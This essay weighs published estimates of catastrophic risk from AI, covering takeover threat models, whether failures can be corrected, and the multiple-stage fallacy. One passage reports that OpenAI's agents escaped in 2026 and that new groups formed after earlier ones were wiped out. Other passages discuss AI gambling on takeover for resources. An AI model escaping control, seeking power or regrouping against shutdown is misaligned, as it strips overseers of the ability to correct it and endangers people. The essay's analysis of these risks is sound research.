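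MacAskill's objection is harder to answer. He thinks the book moves too quickly from AI whose goals are imperfect to AI that would try to take over. Suppose an AI can have 1% of the world's resources for certain, or attempt a takeover with a 10% chance of getting everything. It should gamble if it values each extra unit of resources equally, but take the 1% if it values the first few units far more than the rest. Developers might be able to train an AI to be cautious like this even if they got its other goals somewhat wrong. The pessimists can reply that such caution prevents a takeover attempt only while the attempt is risky, because an AI that was sure to win could take everything without gambling.

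Kaveh (2026), a physicist, doubts in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that any AI could be so sure. He accepts that superintelligence is possible and might have the wrong goals, but argues that being smarter doesn't guarantee victory in the real world as it does in chess. Moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and preparations on that scale would be hard to hide. This is a fair objection to stories in which everyone dies within a few years. It counts for less against Ord's estimate, because an AI could permanently take control without killing everyone or replacing the economy quickly.

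### Whether people could correct a failure

Engineers usually make things safe by watching them fail. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that this stops working once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from the failure. Developers can experiment on weaker systems, but those differ from the dangerous one in a crucial way, because they can't take over. A safety method therefore has to work on the first system that could take over, without having been tested on one. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't retrieve after launch.

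Bensinger adds a reason to expect the first try to go badly. In computer security, robust software has almost always lagged far behind software that merely works. Neural networks are even harder to secure because nobody can read them the way they read a program, and developers are rushing to build them.

MacAskill thinks this part of the argument depends on a sudden jump in ability. If AI improves gradually, each system is only a little more capable than one that people have already studied, and the earlier systems can help to check the later ones. The events of 2026 fit his picture reasonably well, since people noticed that OpenAI's agents had escaped and the company shut them down. But according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed little until the end of July, and in August the situation turned out to have been much worse than its first announcements implied. New groups of agents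 also formed after earlier ones had been wiped out. So people could correct the failure, but only slowly, and more capable agents might not have given them the time.

In October the evaluation group METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. The best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had a veto over the review but removed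 nothing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) made several separate arguments for low risk, claiming that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. METR's agreement rests mostly on the models' limited capabilities, a reason that weakens with each more capable model. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of the report that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

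The pessimists can fairly argue that the risk is low now mainly because AI systems are too weak to take over, and that every AI company is working to make them stronger. But METR found only that Anthropic had failed to rule out dangerous goals, so the pessimists can't claim that it found any. Ord's side can reply that there is still time to improve the methods for ruling them out, and that outsiders are now saying publicly where those methods fall short. The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence for Ord's side, because systems too weak to take over would have failed to do so whether Ord or Yudkowsky was right.

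Much of the gap between Ord and Yudkowsky could come from this premise alone. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe given AGI is 10% if people can keep correcting failures and 90% if they can't. Then Ord's 20% implies a one in eight chance that they can't. A reader who thinks the two cases equally likely would get 50%, which is far above Ord's estimate and far below Yudkowsky's.

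### Whether developers would stop

All this would matter less if companies stopped before building a system they couldn't control. The pessimists expect them to keep going, because a company that stops alone only lets its rivals build it first. In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky argues that even if the leading developer held back, others could build the same thing within a few years as knowledge and hardware spread.

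Anthropic is a useful test, since it takes the danger more seriously than most companies. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a defence of its record by Amodei, who runs the company. Amodei calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the standard for everyone by showing that companies can build AI responsibly. He says this works far better if the company is at the frontier. But that gives a cautious company a reason to keep up with reckless ones. A critic, Nathan Calvin, listed $500 billion in deals for computing power and a new safety policy that dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei said the new policy was necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly steps the company had taken for safety, including delaying Mythos.

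In 2023 Bensinger complained that neither the field nor the wider world was taking the problem seriously. There is now more evidence that they are. Cotra notes that after the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. A number of researchers and industry leaders now want AI development as a whole to slow down. Ord expected near misses to produce this kind of response, and he assumed one when he estimated the risk at 1 in 10. But the pessimists think survival requires stopping until somebody has solved alignment, and slowing some training is far short of that.

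Even so, Bensinger and colleagues say that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe. Anyone who puts the total risk above 90% is therefore also predicting that governments won't respond aggressively enough, and the arguments about goals and training don't support that prediction. Someone who is 95% sure that AGI would be catastrophic, but gives governments a one in three chance of preventing AGI from being built this century, should put the total risk at no more than about 63%.

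## The dispute over how to turn the arguments into a number

Two people can agree on most of the evidence about AI and still reach very different probabilities because they combine their judgements differently. Ord multiplies two factors, while other people multiply five or six and usually get a smaller result. The pessimists think that multiplying the probabilities of many stages tends to produce numbers that are too low, and that this is one reason other people's estimates are so far below theirs.

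### The multiple-stage fallacy

The main example in Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1 in 64. By March 2016 Trump had got through four of them. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of getting through the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

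Yudkowsky thinks three mistakes usually lie behind such forecasts. First, people update too little as they go down the list. They should judge each stage as though the earlier ones had already happened, and a Trump who had won four stages would probably be a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed. It is hard to revise one's views that far in response to an imagined event. Second, people forget that there may be other routes to the outcome. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, on the reference site Arbital, Trump won so many delegates that the convention fight in Silver's sixth stage never took place. Third, people avoid extreme probabilities. If they never give any stage more than 80%, a list of ten stages will put the chance of any outcome at 11% or less.

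Yudkowsky concluded that people shouldn't reason this way at all. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance that cryonics would work was Yudkowsky's other example, disagreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and he thought two examples were too few to condemn a method. Businesses often predict how many people will buy something by multiplying the rates for each step before a purchase, and Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled that the best forecasters in a large forecasting tournament did the same all the time.

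Nobody can measure the rate at which AI systems take over, though, the way businesses can measure their rates. Kaufman also admits that it is hard to properly imagine that several surprising things have already happened. But multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, so a critic still has to show which inputs are wrong.

Most of the charge does not apply to Ord's estimate. A reluctance to use extreme probabilities would pull his two factors towards 50% each and their product towards 25%, which is higher than his 10%. Other routes to catastrophe matter little, because his second factor, the 20%, covers every way of losing control to AGI once it exists. The part about updating on earlier steps is a bigger problem for his estimate. If humanity has built AGI, then no treaty stopped it, and it may well have come before people were ready. The 20% should be Ord's estimate for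 that world, and it is too low if he was picturing something closer to the world of 2020.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-documented case is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first made public in April 2021 while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or hacking, that makes and carries out plans, and that understands what it could gain from power. Carlsmith multiplied six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. Soares gave his own numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

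| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
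| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 69% |

Soares called 5% "much too low". He preferred a shorter, three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. He gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought 77% was probably still too low, because it left out catastrophes that don't fit the premises. He got 69% with the longer list, and he took the lower figure as a sign that he was committing the fallacy himself when he used that list.

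Soares objects to the method because anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each premise about 50%. Multiplying six such probabilities gives about 1.5%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the argument's format.

Carlsmith had already listed the same three biases in his report and called his estimate a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some premise were false. But he pointed out that a short argument can hide how many things have to be true. His own three-premise version, at 65%, 35% and 20%, also came to about 5%. That would be good evidence against Soares if Carlsmith had estimated it from scratch, but he deliberately made the two versions consistent.

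In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some claims do require many separate things to happen, and that you should then multiply their probabilities. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thought an argument should be divided where it naturally divides. On his view, the case for catastrophe has at least two stages, since AI has to arrive and people have to die as a result, and three stages was still close to the minimum. He also doubted that the routes his premises left out made up more than half of the risk.

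The table gives Carlsmith some support. Soares's product is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and a factor of more than five comes from two premises on which they disagree about AI itself, the ones about building safe AI and about damage growing into a complete loss of power. If Carlsmith had merely been reluctant to give high numbers, the gap should be spread more evenly across the premises. He also gave probabilities as high as 80% and 95% where he thought the evidence justified them.

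Soares was still right that the premises hang together more than they might seem to. Suppose that three safeguards could each prevent a catastrophe, and that humanity is equally likely to turn out competent or incompetent at handling AI. If it is competent, each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing. If it is incompetent, each has a 90% chance. Before anyone knows which is true, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying 50% three times gives 12.5%. But the real chance that all three fail is about 36%:

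0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.36

If the first safeguard fails, that is evidence of incompetence, so it should raise the expected chance that the second fails from 50% to 82%. Two failures should raise the chance that the third fails to 89%. With six safeguards, carelessly multiplying six 50% chances together gives a 1.6% chance that all of them fail, but the correct answer is about 27%.

Carlsmith accepted that something like this could affect his numbers. He was already thinking of raising the probability of his fifth premise, because a world in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may well be one in which it can do far worse. But he saw no strong reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when AGI arrives or how well governments respond. The best common cause he could suggest was that "Eliezer is right about stuff", in which case each confirmed prediction would be a reason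 to trust Yudkowsky's others.

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to over 10%. He had said from the start that the number was unstable. It varied between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and ranged from 1% to 40% when he used his low and high inputs.

Removing the first premise, about whether the AI becomes possible, allows a comparison with Ord's second factor, which is 20%. Carlsmith's original numbers then give about 8%, and Soares's three-premise version gives 90%. Ord's figure is much closer to Carlsmith's, even though Ord used only two factors and so had little opportunity to reach a low answer through multiplication.

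### Whether survival or catastrophe is the narrow target

Carlsmith also worded his argument positively, as a list of ways people might avoid catastrophe, and got a 95% chance of survival. Soares objected that this is the same calculation in reverse, since any one of the ways is enough to survive. He wanted an argument in which survival requires several things at once, and gave the example of at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that people might not need all three to survive, for instance if alignment were easy enough for a mediocre research community to manage in less time.

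Soares (So8res, 2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, developed this into a full argument that the chance of catastrophe within our lifetimes is above 90%. He thinks most possible outcomes are ruinous and that we avoid them only if several conditions all hold. Some leading organisation must have a workable plan for using AGI to stop anyone else from destroying the world, and enough time to carry it out. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, largely without an AGI to study. The organisation must also be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and it must not leak the technology.

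Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, had a similar worry. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he says that asking how people might avoid a catastrophe, rather than how they might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely, may bias estimates downwards. People could get to 2070 without a catastrophe and still be at risk of one afterwards.

One objection is that Soares commits the fallacy in reverse, by listing so many requirements for survival that survival looks hopeless. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* raises this problem for arguments that list many routes to an outcome. Soares considers the objection and agrees that his requirements are correlated. A civilisation able to meet one is more likely to meet the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances of meeting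 each requirement. He also says that listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. But he thinks that chance is small, citing the American government's response to COVID-19, which included banning private testing.

This is a good answer to the charge, but it changes what the argument depends on. In the example above, if three things must all go right and each has a 50% chance, survival is also about 36% likely rather than 12.5%. Survival falls below 10% only if the chance that humanity is competent is below about 14%. A 20% chance of competence gives a 15% chance of survival. So Soares's estimate depends on near certainty that humanity will handle AI badly and that doing so would be fatal. A commenter on his post, titotal, complained that it doesn't even state the premise that an early rogue AI would win.

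Carlsmith felt that the catastrophe he described was "a very specific way things could go", and that forecasts of that kind are generally wrong. Soares has the opposite instinct, that survival is the outcome that needs a detailed story. Either outcome can look specific when described in enough detail, so neither instinct should count for much unless there is a reason to think that one outcome needs more luck than the other.

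### What uncertainty implies

Ord bases his estimate on uncertainty instead of a list of stages. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he doesn't know what probability a perfectly informed person would give, so he averages over a broad range of probabilities. He saw no reason to start from a tiny probability and demand that others prove it wrong. Once AI has displaced humans as the most intelligent beings, he put the chance that humans lose control "somewhere between 5% and 95%". He also suggested that people who say nobody knows what AI will look like are sensibly pointing out that one can't then claim a 90% risk.

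The first half of this is a good argument against very low estimates, including those of people who think ignorance is a reason to relax. But it doesn't produce Ord's number. If every value from 5% to 95% is equally likely, the average is 50%, and with his first factor the total would be 25% rather than 10%. To get 20%, he must think low values are much more likely than high ones. If 5% and 95% were the only two possibilities, for example, he would have to think 5% was five times as likely. He may have good reasons for that, but they have to come from what he knows about AI and its developers.

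The pessimists reject the other half. Commenting on Carlsmith's draft in 2021, Bensinger wrote that "Uncertainty isn't an argument for optimism", and that a 5% chance of disaster is just as confident a claim as a 95% chance. Soares's picture, in which most possible outcomes are ruinous, goes further, because it would justify a high number even if nobody could say which outcome was coming. If a million people each buy one ticket in a lottery, you can know nothing about who will win and still be almost certain that your neighbour won't. So Ord's suggestion fails as a general rule, because someone can be ignorant of the details and still be very confident about the result.

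In the lottery, however, you know how many tickets there are. With AI, people disagree about what share of the systems developers might plausibly build would leave humanity in control. That share depends on how well developers can select for good behaviour. Suppose someone is 80% sure that Soares is right and that only 2% of outcomes are good, but thinks there is a 20% chance that careful training makes 80% of them good. Their estimate of the risk should be about 82%. To justify an estimate above 90%, they would need strong evidence that Soares is right.

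Bensinger's point about confidence also applies to his own side. If a 95% estimate is as confident as a 5% one, then someone who finds both sets of arguments hard to judge should move away from both extremes. That would put many people above Ord's 20% estimate of the risk once AGI exists, but below 90%. Ord can also appeal less to ignorance than he did in 2020, because it is now clear that companies will build agents.

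### Whether published estimates lean low

In the same discussion of Carlsmith's draft, Bensinger accused effective altruists of repeatedly publishing estimates of AI risk that were too low. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote that there was "at least" a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, without giving an upper bound. In 2017 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI within a century at 1–10%. Bensinger believed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would have put the risk of existential catastrophe alone, with no time limit, above 10%. He suspected that people who privately believe the risk is 25% or 70% look for reasons to give a figure under 10%, because they don't want to sound like cranks.

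Rohin Shah offered to bet against the 80% claim, and the exchange led to Bensinger's 2021 survey. The survey's medians of 20% and 30% suggest that 80,000 Hours's range was a poor summary of what people in the field thought, but they don't show whether the 80% claim was right.

Carlsmith replied that he had tried to avoid both errors. He agreed that planning around the higher estimates can be prudent, but thought this was a separate question from what the probability is. One also can't simply adopt the consensus of safety researchers, as one can with climate scientists, because people who think AI is dangerous are the most likely to enter the field. Carlsmith noted in his report that this selection applied to him and to most of the people he talked to about the subject. His estimate later moved in the direction Bensinger wanted, which fits the charge but doesn't prove it, because people also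 change their minds for good reasons.

This criticism applies only partly to Ord's reliance on experts. The AI researchers and members of the public behind his 50% for AGI had little reason to protect the reputation of effective altruism. For the second factor, he cited the pessimism of alignment researchers but didn't adopt their numbers. If he had treated them as he treated the experts on timing, and used the 30% from Bensinger's survey, his total would have been 15%. Even that may be a little low, because the survey didn't take AGI as given, but adjusting for the tendency of more worried people to choose alignment work would lower it again.

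A low estimate can also influence later ones. When Carlsmith defended his 5%, he listed the public estimates that came to mind, starting with Ord's 10%. If Ord's figure was too low, later writers who checked their own estimates against it would have found them more reasonable than they should have.

### The 2.6% estimate

The argument about stages came up again after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. In a review called "Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies", a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He listed five things that could prevent it. There was a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that ordinary training is enough to align them, a 70% chance that better methods work if it isn't, a 60% chance that people shut AI down after a near miss, and a 20% chance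 that AI can't defeat humanity anyway. Multiplying the chances that each of these fails gives his total:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

He denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, since he had estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had gone wrong. He also pointed out that giving each of five steps a 90% chance of going wrong produces an overall probability of only 59%. Reaching 90% overall requires an average of about 98% per step.

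Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the estimate contains all three mistakes. His best evidence concerns the two steps about alignment. The third step assumes that ordinary training has already failed, yet the reasons given for optimism there include directing the AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments, which are much the same methods. Harms also thinks the near-miss step requires several things to happen. The AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, act together, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He also objects to using a modest general guess at each step. Doing that for every year of the coming century, with a 99% chance of getting through each one safely, would give a 63% chance of doom simply because there are a hundred years.

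Some of Harms's other criticisms were weaker. A commenter pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had used the name of one training method as shorthand for current alignment methods, and Harms agreed that his criticism had been too narrow. The estimate also leaves out deliberate misuse of AI, but Bentham's Bulldog had given a separate figure of about 8% for other kinds of catastrophe.

The double counting makes a large difference. If the failure of ordinary training shows that alignment is hard, so that better methods then fail 60% of the time instead of 30%, the total rises to 5.2%. If a world that has failed twice is also worse at responding to near misses, and fails to shut AI down 70% of the time instead of 40%, the total is about 9%. These two fairly modest corrections bring the estimate close to Ord's, and Harms says that Bentham's Bulldog, by his own standards, should be nearer to Ord.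 Reaching Yudkowsky's number from there would require rejecting the 70% chance that ordinary training works, and no rule about combining probabilities can show that that figure is wrong.

Harms recommends replacing the five stages with two questions: whether humanity will build superintelligence, and whether things will go well if it does. Ord asked nearly the same questions in 2020. Harms thinks that anyone who gives less than a 5% chance of doom once superintelligence exists is overconfident or uninformed, and Ord's estimate of 20% is well above that.
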